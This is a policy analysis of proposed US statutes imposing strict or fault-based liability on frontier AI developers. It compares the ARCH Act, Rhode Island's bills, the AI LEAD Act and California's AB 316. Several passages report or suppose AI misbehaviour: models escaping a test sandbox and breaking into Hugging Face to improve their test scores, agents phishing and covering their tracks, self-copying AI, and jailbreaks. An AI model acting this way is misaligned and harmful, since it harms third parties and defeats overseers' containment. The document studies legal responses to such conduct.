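# Drafting choices in proposed statutes imposing strict liability on frontier AI developers

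## What strict liability does, and which statutes have been proposed

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, however careful one was. Since 2024, a few scholars, advocacy groups and lawmakers in the United States have drafted statutes that would put this duty on frontier developers, the companies that train or control the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, no legislature has enacted any of these drafts.

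An injured person can already sue an AI developer under tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one private party must compensate another. The drafters want to change what the injured person has to prove, which would also change what a developer has reason to do before anyone gets hurt.

### Four bases for liability

Under negligence, the default rule, a person pays only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting owes damages, but a careful driver who hits a child running out between parked cars usually owes nothing, even if the child is just as badly hurt.

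Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. If someone's tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, the keeper has to pay damages, however well built the cage was. The neighbour still has to prove that the tiger caused the injuries. Similarly, a victim suing an AI developer under strict liability would have to prove that the model caused the harm, and much of the evidence may be on the developer's own servers.

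Product liability applies to goods. In its strict form, the maker's care is irrelevant, but the product must have a defect. A kettle is defective if its handle comes off and the buyer is scalded, but a kitchen knife is not defective just because it cuts the buyer's finger. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill of 2025, would apply this body of law to AI systems. A developer would be liable for a defective system even if it had "exercised all possible care". Someone would still have to decide what counts as a defect in a system whose behaviour nobody fully specified.

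The common law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, without requiring a defect. For example, a contractor who blasts rock near houses pays for cracked walls even if every charge was the right size. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts and legislatures to treat frontier AI the same way. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) relies on the test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under that test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

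Training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is plainly not in common usage. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, and the total used in training measures a model's training compute.) The risk half of the test is harder. Weil argues that it covers a system that could plausibly cause more than $500 million in damage and that no one knows how to make safe, but he grants that courts may be reluctant to class any kind of software development with blasting.

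That reluctance is a good reason to want a statute. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, as a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so a judge need not apply the test. A sceptic can fairly object that people dispute whether frontier models are abnormally dangerous in the way dynamite is, and that a legislature would be settling the question by definition.

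A hypothetical in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) shows how much these rules differ. A user tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and covers its tracks, so that a careful user would neither prevent nor notice it. Under negligence, the strangers must identify a precaution that the developer skipped and that would have stopped the theft, which may be impossible. Under product liability, they must show a defect. The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities probably does not help them either, because their loss is financial and the Restatement test concerns physical harm. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill to fill this gap. It would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor anyone who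 had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

### The economic case

The incentive argument for strict liability goes back to Steven Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard. In a 1980 article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, he distinguished how carefully people do a risky activity from how much of it they do. A court applying negligence considers only the care it can observe, and rarely considers the amount of activity.

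Weil expects courts in AI cases to check whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with those capabilities at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it. He compares this to a case in which an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian. In his example, the court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough.

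If a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, its expected cost is $100 million. A $30 million safeguard that halves the chance would cut that expected cost by $50 million, so it is worth buying. A strictly liable developer that could pay the damages will buy it out of self-interest. Under negligence, the developer has the same incentive only if it expects a court to learn that the safeguard existed, see that it was missing, and find that a reasonable company would have had it.

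Even after the developer buys the $30 million safeguard, each release carries $50 million of expected harm that no known precaution removes. Suppose a release would earn $60 million before any spending on safety. Under negligence, the developer subtracts the $30 million for the safeguard, expects a $30 million profit and goes ahead, because a company that has taken due care owes nothing for the harm that remains. Under strict liability, it must also subtract the $50 million, so it expects a $20 million loss and holds the release back until it can make the model safer.

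In general terms, let B(n) be what a developer earns from n releases, c its spending on care per release, and H(c) the expected harm that remains after that spending. If earnings measure the benefit to society, society's net gain is

B(n) − n × (c + H(c)).

A strictly liable developer pays an average of H(c) in damages per release, so its profit equals the net benefit to society, and it chooses the level of care and number of releases that are best for everyone. Under negligence, a developer that spends the legally required amount c* on care does not pay for the harm, so its profit is B(n) − n × c*. It will keep releasing models until one more brings in only c*, although that last release costs society c* + H(c*).

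The argument about precautions that courts cannot see may matter more for AI than the argument about activity. Weil lists several measures that developers are best placed to identify, including changes to a system's basic architecture, more investment in alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) and long internal trials before release. A jury seems unlikely to decide that a laboratory should have put twice as many people on alignment. Weil also points out that a failure of care would be hard to prove if nobody had yet thought of the better method. A negligence rule therefore gives a company little reason to look for one. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary published with the ARCH Act, makes the point from the victim's side, saying that the relevant design and safety choices are hidden inside a few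 companies' laboratories.

Weil says the strongest argument against his position is that it would chill innovation. He replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they do, so a model that creates more value than harm should still be profitable to build. This reply works if the developer collects most of the value, but it can fail when much of the value goes to others. Suppose the release in the example also brings the public $40 million in benefits that nobody pays the developer for. Society would then gain $20 million from the release, but the developer would still lose $20 million and so would hold it back. Nobody knows how large such spillovers are for frontier models. A defender of strict liability can reasonably say that a subsidy is a better way to reward them than leaving bystanders to bear the losses.

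Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, worries about fifty states having fifty different rules, applied by judges without technical training. Weil, answering him in 2025, claimed that strict liability avoids a patchwork entirely because it contains no compliance standard that could vary from state to state. That is true of the standard of care, but other parts of a statute can still vary, and the drafts differ over which models and harms are covered and who besides the developer must pay.

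### Developers that cannot pay

All of this assumes that the developer can pay the damages it may owe. A company with too few assets to do so is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it only up to the point of bankruptcy.

If the developer in the earlier example of the $30 million safeguard has only $2 billion to lose, a disaster that costs the public $10 billion costs the company at most $2 billion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the company's expected loss is $20 million, so halving that chance saves it $10 million. It will not spend $30 million to do so, even though the public would gain $50 million. The safeguard is worth its price to the developer only if the developer has at least $6 billion to lose.

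The $2 billion company has even less incentive to take precautions that make a disaster less harmful rather than less likely. Cutting the harm from $10 billion to $5 billion also saves the public $50 million in expectation, but it saves the company nothing because either disaster would wipe out all its assets.

Strict liability can even deter such a company less than negligence would. Suppose a developer has $4 billion, and a court would notice the missing safeguard and hold the company liable for the whole disaster. Under negligence, buying the safeguard removes all of the developer's liability, which is worth $40 million to it, so it spends the $30 million. Under strict liability, the developer is still liable for the remaining risk, so the safeguard saves it only $20 million and it doesn't buy it. Negligence has this advantage only for precautions that a court can check. Still, the advantage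 is a reason not to enact a strict liability rule on its own, and advocates of strict liability seldom mention it.

Weil accepts that frontier AI creates uninsurable risks, meaning risks of harm so large that full compensation would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. He would therefore add compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the larger risk.

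### The proposals

The drafting history starts with California's SB 1047, a fault-based bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to adopt listed safeguards, including a written safety protocol and the means to shut a model down, and it tied liability to failure to comply. Weil praised the bill but objected that a developer that had adopted every listed safeguard would escape liability even if its model caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Later drafts reuse parts of the bill. The ARCH Act, for example, includes the 10²⁶ figure, which SB 1047 shared with a Biden administration executive order.

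While SB 1047 was still before the legislature, the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) urged Congress to treat development of the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. For systems one tier below, it proposed only a rebuttable presumption of negligence, under which a court assumes the developer was careless until the developer proves otherwise. The ARCH Act keeps only the top tier. The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, wrote model acts for Congress in 2024 and 2025. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) combines what the group calls civil liability reform with hardware monitoring, emergency powers and permits based on private audits, while the ARCH Act relies almost entirely on liability.

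Rhode Island came closest to a statute of the kind Weil wants. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) describes S 358 and its House companion, H 5224, as making developers liable for accidental harm to people who were not using the system. A developer could avoid liability by showing that the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. A careful developer would therefore still be liable if its model fell short of that standard. A Senate committee recommended holding S 358 for further study on March 18, 2025, and FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) lists no later action.

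Another attempt, H 8052, followed in 2026. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists among the session's failures a bill, filed only in the House, to create a civil claim for "individuals injured by artificial intelligence". That description fits H 8052. That session, the legislature passed narrower rules on companion chatbots, AI in mental health treatment and AI note-taking in medical visits.

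Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act as S. 2937 on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. The bill covers nearly all AI, not only frontier models, and would let claimants sue for negligence in design or warnings, for breach of an express warranty, or under strict liability for a defect. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a similar combination of claims in Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, which is nearly 300 pages long.

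| Proposal | Author | Date | Basis of liability | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Sen. Scott Wiener | February 2024 | Fault: failure to adopt required safeguards | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Academic proposal | Weil | From 2024 | Strict, as an abnormally dangerous activity, with punitive damages and compulsory insurance | Not a bill; its author helped design Rhode Island's S 358 |
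| Model acts for Congress | Center for AI Policy | 2024 and April 2025 | Civil liability reform within a permit system | Model texts, not law |
| S 358 / H 5224 (Rhode Island) | Sen. Victoria Gu, Rep. Lauren Carson | 2025 | Strict as to the developer's own care; the model must fall short of a human standard | Not law; Senate committee set S 358 aside for study in March 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 (federal) | Sens. Dick Durbin, Josh Hawley | September 2025 | Negligence, warranty, and strict liability for defects | No known action since introduction; lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 |
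| H 8052 (Rhode Island) | House bill | 2026 | Civil claim for people injured by AI | Failed in the 2026 session |
| ARCH Act | Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | Strict, as an abnormally dangerous activity, for catastrophic harm only | Model bill; no known introduction in any state |

Some legislation would instead reduce developers' liability. Illinois's SB 3444 would free developers from responsibility for mass deaths or $1 billion in property damage if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety plans. OpenAI supported the bill in the spring of 2026 and Anthropic opposed it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

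### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a review by the law firm Dickinson Wright, also describes an attack on the software registry RubyGems, which independent researchers tied to OpenAI's agents, and reported attempts against US government agencies. The ARCH Act would probably not have covered these intrusions, because its thresholds are 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The incidents drew attention to liability in Congress, but most of the proposals that followed did not impose strict liability.

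The quickest response was a proposal by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). By September, CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for developers, a term from negligence law.

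On October 1, Hawley, who had co-sponsored strict liability for defects a year earlier, joined Senator Chris Murphy in announcing an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose liability only for fault. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and developers for leaving out reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, what the agent could do. A developer that had installed every reasonable safeguard and still lost control of its agents would not be liable.

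On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft House bill, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could mean strict liability or only a lighter burden of proof.

The clearest new strict liability bill is New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on October 5. It would treat chatbots as products and make their providers liable for injuries to users even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. One committee approved it on October 19 and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Neither house has passed it. The bill applies to any business that offers a chatbot. Its rule on injuries to users would not help the phishing victims in Weil's example, who never used the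 system.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one business group has already asked the new majority for AI liability rules. The more pressing question for the state drafts is whether Congress will override state law. The Senate proposal of September would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, and a draft that Anthropic circulated in October would override some state laws, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on frontier AI, would override only state laws less stringent than itself. A state that enacted the ARCH Act would have a fair chance of keeping it under Trahan's wording, but might lose it under the broader clauses before anyone had sued.

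## What event makes the developer liable

The drafts differ on what event makes a developer liable, and therefore on what victims must prove. The ARCH Act would impose liability only if a frontier model causes a catastrophe. The Rhode Island bills require an AI system to have done something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it, and the strict-liability part of the AI LEAD Act requires a defective product to have hurt someone. A developer could be liable under any of these rules even if it took every known precaution.

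### Catastrophe: the ARCH Act

Section 5(a) of the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous. Section 5(b) makes a frontier developer "strictly liable for all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". A victim has to prove that the defendant is a frontier developer, that it helped make the model, that the model caused the harm, and that the harm was catastrophic (100 deaths, for example). The developer is liable regardless of how the model came to cause the harm or what the developer did to prevent it.

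Read literally, section 5(b) makes every frontier developer liable for harm from any frontier model, including a competitor's. Section 6 corrects this by limiting liability to developers in the "chain of development" of the model that caused the harm, but it would be simpler to write "a frontier AI model that it developed" in section 5(b).

It is also unclear whether the harm must be foreseeable. If a developer publishes its model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy), section 5(d) limits its liability to "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes. Section 5(b) has no such limit, so a court would probably infer that other developers are liable for unforeseeable catastrophes too.

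However, section 5(a) also refers to the common law, where strict liability has a narrower scope. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes it as covering foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity dangerous. A blasting contractor is strictly liable if flying rock hits a pedestrian, but not if one of its trucks does. Suppose a frontier model that dispatches ambulances goes offline because of a billing error, and 100 patients die. The developer would argue that an outage is not the danger that led the legislature to compare AI with dynamite, and the families would point to the word "all". Drafters could settle the question by adding a sentence to the Act.

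### Misconduct: the Rhode Island bills

H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), makes the developer liable if the AI did something that would be negligence, a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong such as fraud or battery) "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". The Assembly's 2026 bill of the same title, H 8052, keeps this test.

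The test is whether a human would be liable for doing what the AI did. An AI agent that empties a stranger's bank account meets it, because a person who did that would be liable for theft. A medical AI that misses a tumour no competent doctor would have seen does not. Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil*, told the House Judiciary Committee that victims should not be left without recourse when an AI's conduct meets this test.

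Many torts and crimes depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires that the speaker knew the statement was false. Both bills deal with this through a rebuttable presumption. The jury presumes that the AI had the required state of mind if a person who acted the same way in similar circumstances would more likely than not have had it. To rebut the presumption, the developer has to persuade the jury, not merely raise a doubt, and it can't argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

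Suppose an agent tells a seller that a payment has gone through, although the bank has just sent the agent a rejection notice. A person who had read the notice would have known the statement was false, so the jury presumes that the agent knew. The developer might rebut that presumption with logs showing that a software fault replaced the notice with a false confirmation.

Under the presumption, the jury only has to decide what an AI system's behaviour would show about a person who acted the same way. TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies, calls the presumption an "unworkable legal fiction" because AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose, but the presumption does not depend on whether they do. Courts already make similar inferences about human defendants, whose intent plaintiffs often prove by circumstantial evidence (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer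 Protection, 2025). Without such a rule, an AI agent could deceive thousands of people and none of them could prove fraud, because no human had meant to deceive them.

### Defect: the AI LEAD Act

The strict liability claim in section 101(a)(4) of the US Senate's AI LEAD Act applies if, when the developer sold or distributed the product, it was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The bill defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer can't avoid liability by arguing that it never designed the behaviour that caused the harm.

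Proving the defect is harder. In many American product cases, the claimant has to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the risk. If a kettle's handle came off, for example, an engineer can testify that a second rivet would have held it. For a frontier model, the change that would have reduced the risk may be a training method that nobody has invented.

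Section 101(b)(1) requires the victim to show an alternative design unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". But it refers to the negligence claim in (a)(1), not the strict claim in (a)(4), so on a literal reading a victim can bring the strict claim without showing an alternative design. A developer would argue that the cross-reference is a mistake, because (b)(1) is about products that are "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase from (a)(4). If a court agreed, the strict claim would be much closer to negligence.

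The same cross-reference can also hurt victims. Section 101(b)(3) lets a court infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, even if nobody can identify the defect. This would help someone injured by an opaque model, but on a literal reading it too applies only to the negligence claim. Judges might allow a similar inference anyway. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Drexel University law professor Anat Lior says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could reasonably infer fault from that alone, without access to the underlying data.

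Weil thinks product liability offers victims only slightly more than negligence does. He testified that the closest it comes to genuine strict liability is the rule for manufacturing defects, which applies when one unit leaves the production line different from the rest. Software rarely has such defects, because copies are almost always identical. For an alleged design defect, a court must compare risks and benefits, so it still has to examine the developer's choices.

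The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis), would have courts consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model, what safety protocols the developer followed and how it tested the model before release. If the developer can't produce the relevant records, the court may draw the worst inference. A good record on all of these points would give the developer a strong defence under this bill but would be irrelevant under the ARCH Act.

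### When a user misuses the model

In Weil's example from *Your AI Breaks It?*, a developer completes all the standard safety work, but someone jailbreaks the model (gets around its safeguards) and uses it to run a massive internet scam. The developer would not be liable under the Rhode Island test, because the user intended the scam. Weil's testimony presents this as deliberate, since current law already makes the scammer liable. The drawback is that scammers are often anonymous or broke, and the bills give developers no new reason to make jailbreaking harder.

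Under the AI LEAD Act, foreseeable misuse counts against the developer. Jailbreaking is foreseeable because developers know that people attempt it, so the dispute would be over whether weak safeguards made the model defective.

The ARCH Act has no exception for misuse, but victims of a catastrophe still have to prove that the model "caused" it. If a terrorist used a model's instructions to kill 100 people, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. Under the common law, courts often hold a blaster liable when a stranger's carelessness sets off the charge, but they are more reluctant when the stranger meant to do harm. Deliberate attacks are among the catastrophes people fear most from frontier AI, so a legislature should decide whether developers are liable for them rather than leave the question to judges.

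### The excuse that the AI acted on its own

Section 4(b) of the ARCH Act bars a developer from arguing that its model "acted autonomously, acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Air Canada tried this kind of defence when it argued that it was not responsible for false information from its website chatbot. A Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument.

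California already has a narrower rule. Governor Newsom signed AB 316 in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). It added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Unlike the ARCH Act, the section applies to AI of any size and harm of any severity.

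TechNet opposed AB 316, arguing that it risked creating strict liability. The privacy committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed an excuse. A September 2025 amendment then made explicit that defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) contains a fictional example that shows how much a victim still has to prove under AB 316. A company skips recommended tests of its navigation software. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and hits a pedestrian. The company can't blame the software's "decision" to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to show that the software's design or testing was inadequate. If the company had done all the tests a reasonable company would do, the pedestrian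 would probably lose a negligence case.

The exception for foreseeability also partly restores the defense that the AI acted on its own. A defendant can't use that defense, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, and the same evidence may support both arguments. The word "unexpectedly" in the ARCH Act rules out the second argument. The Rhode Island bills don't need a similar clause because they make the developer liable for what the AI did.

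AB 316 may have changed few outcomes. According to the Assembly's analysis, no court had tested the autonomy defence. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control an AI system.

### What Rhode Island changed in 2026

A House committee set H 5224 aside for further study on February 11, 2025, the day Weil testified, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). Representative Lauren Carson followed it a year later with H 8052, which kept the human-conduct test but changed much of the text around it.

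| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | People who were not using the AI | Anyone |
| When the claim fails because of a user or an intermediary who modified the AI | They intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended the conduct or it resulted from their negligence |
| What the developer gains by proving that the AI met the human standard of care | An affirmative defense to strict liability | An absolute defense to liability, including under common law and existing statutes |

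The 2025 bill protected only non-users because, as Weil put it, they had not opted in to the risks of frontier AI. Users can read the terms and decide whether the product is worth the risk, but that argument is weak for a teenager talking to a chatbot. H 8052 would let the teenager's family sue if the chatbot's conduct met the human test.

The change from anticipation to negligence makes the developer liable in some cases where no one otherwise would be. Suppose a property manager uses an AI agent to send out repair crews. She knows that such agents sometimes confuse addresses, so she checks a sensible sample of the orders each day. The agent sends a crew to shut off the heating in the wrong building, and the pipes burst. Under H 5224, the developer escapes strict liability because the manager could have anticipated the error. The manager took reasonable care, so she owes nothing either,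 and the building's owner bears the loss. Under H 8052, the developer pays because a human dispatcher who made this mistake would be negligent.

But under H 8052, the victim would normally have to prove that neither the user nor anyone who fine-tuned or otherwise modified the system was negligent, because the absence of such negligence is a condition of the claim. Even a small failure of care by any of them could defeat the claim against the developer if it led to the AI's conduct. It would be fairer to make the developer prove that someone else was negligent, and to reduce its share of the damages accordingly if it does.

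The most important change is to the defenses. Both bills protect a developer that proves its AI "satisfied the standard of care applicable to humans who perform the same function". They also protect it against claims over a "capabilities failure", in which the AI falls short of what the user expected but does nothing that would be a tort or crime for a human. In H 5224, these defenses applied only to the new strict liability claim. They added little there, because a victim has no claim under that bill without showing that the AI's conduct would be wrongful for a human.

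The same clauses in H 8052 would take away rights that victims already have. Suppose a developer promises that its bookkeeping AI never makes errors. The AI makes a subtle mistake that a competent accountant could also have made, and the customer loses $50,000. Today the customer could sue for breach of warranty. Read literally, H 8052 would give the developer an absolute defense.

TechNet called these defenses inadequate, but in cases like this one they would protect its members better than current law does. Both defenses use the term "covered model" for the AI, but H 8052 no longer defines it. A claimant could therefore argue that the defenses protect nobody, and a court would have to guess what the drafters meant.

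The other drafts leave more of existing law in place. Section 8 of the ARCH Act preserves every existing claim, including negligence and product liability, so a victim whose losses are too small for the Act can still sue on those grounds. The AI LEAD Act overrides state law only where the two conflict, and section 304 lets states keep or enact stronger protections.

### How much strictness survives the human standard

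The Rhode Island test is strict in the sense that a developer can be liable without being at fault, even though the test excuses an AI that behaves as well as a careful person. It is closest to the rule for employers, who are generally liable for their employees' negligence on the job, however carefully they hired and trained them. The test treats the AI like the employee and the developer like the employer.

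If a developer is liable only for injuries caused by conduct that would be negligent in a person, liability gives it no financial reason to prevent the others. Suppose an AI causes 14 injuries per million tasks, where a careful human workforce would cause 10, and 4 of the 14 result from such conduct. If each injury costs the victim $100,000, the developer owes $400,000 per million tasks for those 4, so it has reason to spend $300,000 on an upgrade that prevents them. Another $300,000 upgrade that prevented 8 of the remaining 10 injuries would save the public $800,000 but would not reduce the developer's liability.

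Under H 5224, the victims of those other accidents could still sue for ordinary negligence, arguing that a reasonable developer would have bought the second upgrade. H 8052 would let the developer defeat that claim too by showing that its AI met the human standard. That would be a poor rule for a technology that may become much safer than people at some tasks, because the law would not reward improvement beyond the human level.

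TechNet objects that there is no human standard for judging a general-purpose model across all its possible uses. The bills don't require one, because they compare the AI with humans who perform the function it was performing when the injury occurred. This comparison works for driving or bookkeeping but is harder to make for tasks that no person does, such as coordinating thousands of agents at once.

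The human standard barely narrows the developer's liability in the cases that worry safety researchers most. An AI that steals passwords, sabotages a power station or copies itself onto other people's computers is not behaving as a careful human professional would. If the user neither intended the act nor negligently caused it, the developer would be liable, even if the developer had been careful.

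### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a useful test because no outside user was involved. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation that OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*, Vorys adds that the models were looking for information that would help them do better on the test, and that Hugging Face detected and contained the activity.

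Section 5(a) of the ARCH Act covers development and training as well as release, so it would not matter that the damage to Hugging Face happened during an internal test. OpenAI also could not argue as a defense that the models had acted unexpectedly. Hugging Face's claim would still fail because the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. If the same models had shut down hospitals and killed 100 people, the families would not have to prove that OpenAI did anything wrong.

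The Rhode Island bills have no severity threshold, and the human-conduct test is easy to meet because a person who deliberately broke into a company's servers would commit a crime. The jury would presume that the models had the necessary intent. OpenAI could not show that the models met the human standard of care, because a human security tester may not break into an unrelated company to improve his score.

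H 5224 is difficult to apply here because OpenAI was apparently both developer and user, and TechNet (2025) complained that the bill did not define "user". As a user, OpenAI could defeat the strict liability claim by showing that it could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, an unusual argument for a defendant. If OpenAI had also taken reasonable precautions, Hugging Face would lose a negligence claim too.

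H 8052 would work better, but not well. Hugging Face could sue for negligence if OpenAI had been negligent and use the strict claim if OpenAI had not, but would normally have to prove either claim. If the jury thought negligence exactly as likely as not, Hugging Face would lose on both claims, even though one of them had to be sound. A court might avoid this by reading "user" to mean someone other than the developer, but it would be safer for the bill to say so.

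Hugging Face would probably have no strict liability claim under the AI LEAD Act, because the product has to be defective "at the time of sale or distribution" and OpenAI was running an internal test. It might have a claim if the model was already on sale with the same defect. Otherwise it would have to rely on negligence, where the Act would help because "design" includes testing and "harm" includes financial injury.

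Senator Hawley, who co-sponsored the Act, argued at a hearing on September 30 that such a breakout would trigger recalls or lawsuits in other industries (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The Act's strict liability clause would probably not have covered it. Replacing "sale or distribution" with "sale, distribution or use" would help cover such cases.

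Even a liable developer may owe little in damages. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post from soon after the intrusion, claimed that Hugging Face could not sue because it had suffered no meaningful harm. Another replied that the company could claim the cost of cleaning up, including a forensic investigation. Even if so, that cost would be trivial for OpenAI. For incidents like this, a court order may matter more than damages. The AI Agent Accountability Act, the fault-based bill that Hawley and Murphy announced in October, would let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop developers and operators from committing hacking offences, according to MeriTalk.

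### Would strict liability discourage safety work?

In its 2026 letter, TechNet argues that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". On this reasoning, a careful company wastes the money it spends on safety if it has to pay after an accident just as a careless company would.

This overlooks the accidents that the careful company avoids. A strictly liable developer, like the buyer of the $30 million safeguard earlier, gains from any precaution that costs less than the damages it prevents, even if no court asks about it. Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers know more about their systems' weaknesses than any regulator. If they must pay whether or not they followed best practices, they have a reason to use that knowledge.

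TechNet's objection is stronger when a developer could not pay the full damages, because negligence can sometimes deter such a developer better than strict liability can. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can still push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

However, a negligence standard can discourage companies from looking for problems. As another commenter on the forum post points out, if a company finds evidence of a risk and releases its model anyway, a victim can use that evidence to prove negligence. Negligence is harder to prove against a company that never looked. Under strict liability, the company is liable either way, so it has less reason to avoid looking.

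TechNet wants the bill to include defenses for reasonable care, state-of-the-art compliance and adherence to recognised safety frameworks. A reasonable care defense would turn strict liability back into negligence, with the burden of proof on the developer. TechNet also warns in its letter that tracing an injury to a specific development decision is exceptionally difficult. That is true, but it is a better argument against negligence. H 8052 only requires the victim to trace the injury to the AI's conduct, whereas a negligence claim would also require them to connect it to something the developer failed to do.

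### What developers can see

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objects that a developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how deployers use its model. It argues that whoever controls a step in an AI system's development should be responsible for that step. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) repeats the argument against H 8052 in nearly the same words, and still describes the bill as covering only harm to non-users.

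Both Rhode Island bills already exclude many of the cases the coalition has in mind. Under H 8052, for example, the developer is not liable if a deployer negligently connects a chatbot to a hospital's drug pumps. The bills target cases where the deployer behaved sensibly and the AI did something wrongful anyway. In those cases, the cause is more likely to be the model's training, which only the developer controls.

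The coalition is right that developers would sometimes pay for risks that deployers choose. If one firm uses an agent to book restaurant tables and another uses it to move large sums of money, the same flaw will cause far larger losses at the second firm, even though neither is negligent. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond by forbidding some uses, monitoring others and charging more where the stakes are high. A developer that publishes the model's weights can do much less, because it may never learn who is running the model.

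## Which developers are covered

Even a victim with a strong case loses if the statute doesn't cover the defendant or the model that caused the harm. The ARCH Act and Rhode Island's 2025 bill, H 5224, use a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. H 5224 adds a minimum training cost, and the ARCH Act adds a test of what the model can do. Other texts use benchmark scores or company size, as California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, does with company size. Rhode Island's 2026 bill, H 8052, has no threshold.

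| Test | Example | What someone must prove | Who holds the evidence | How a developer might stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
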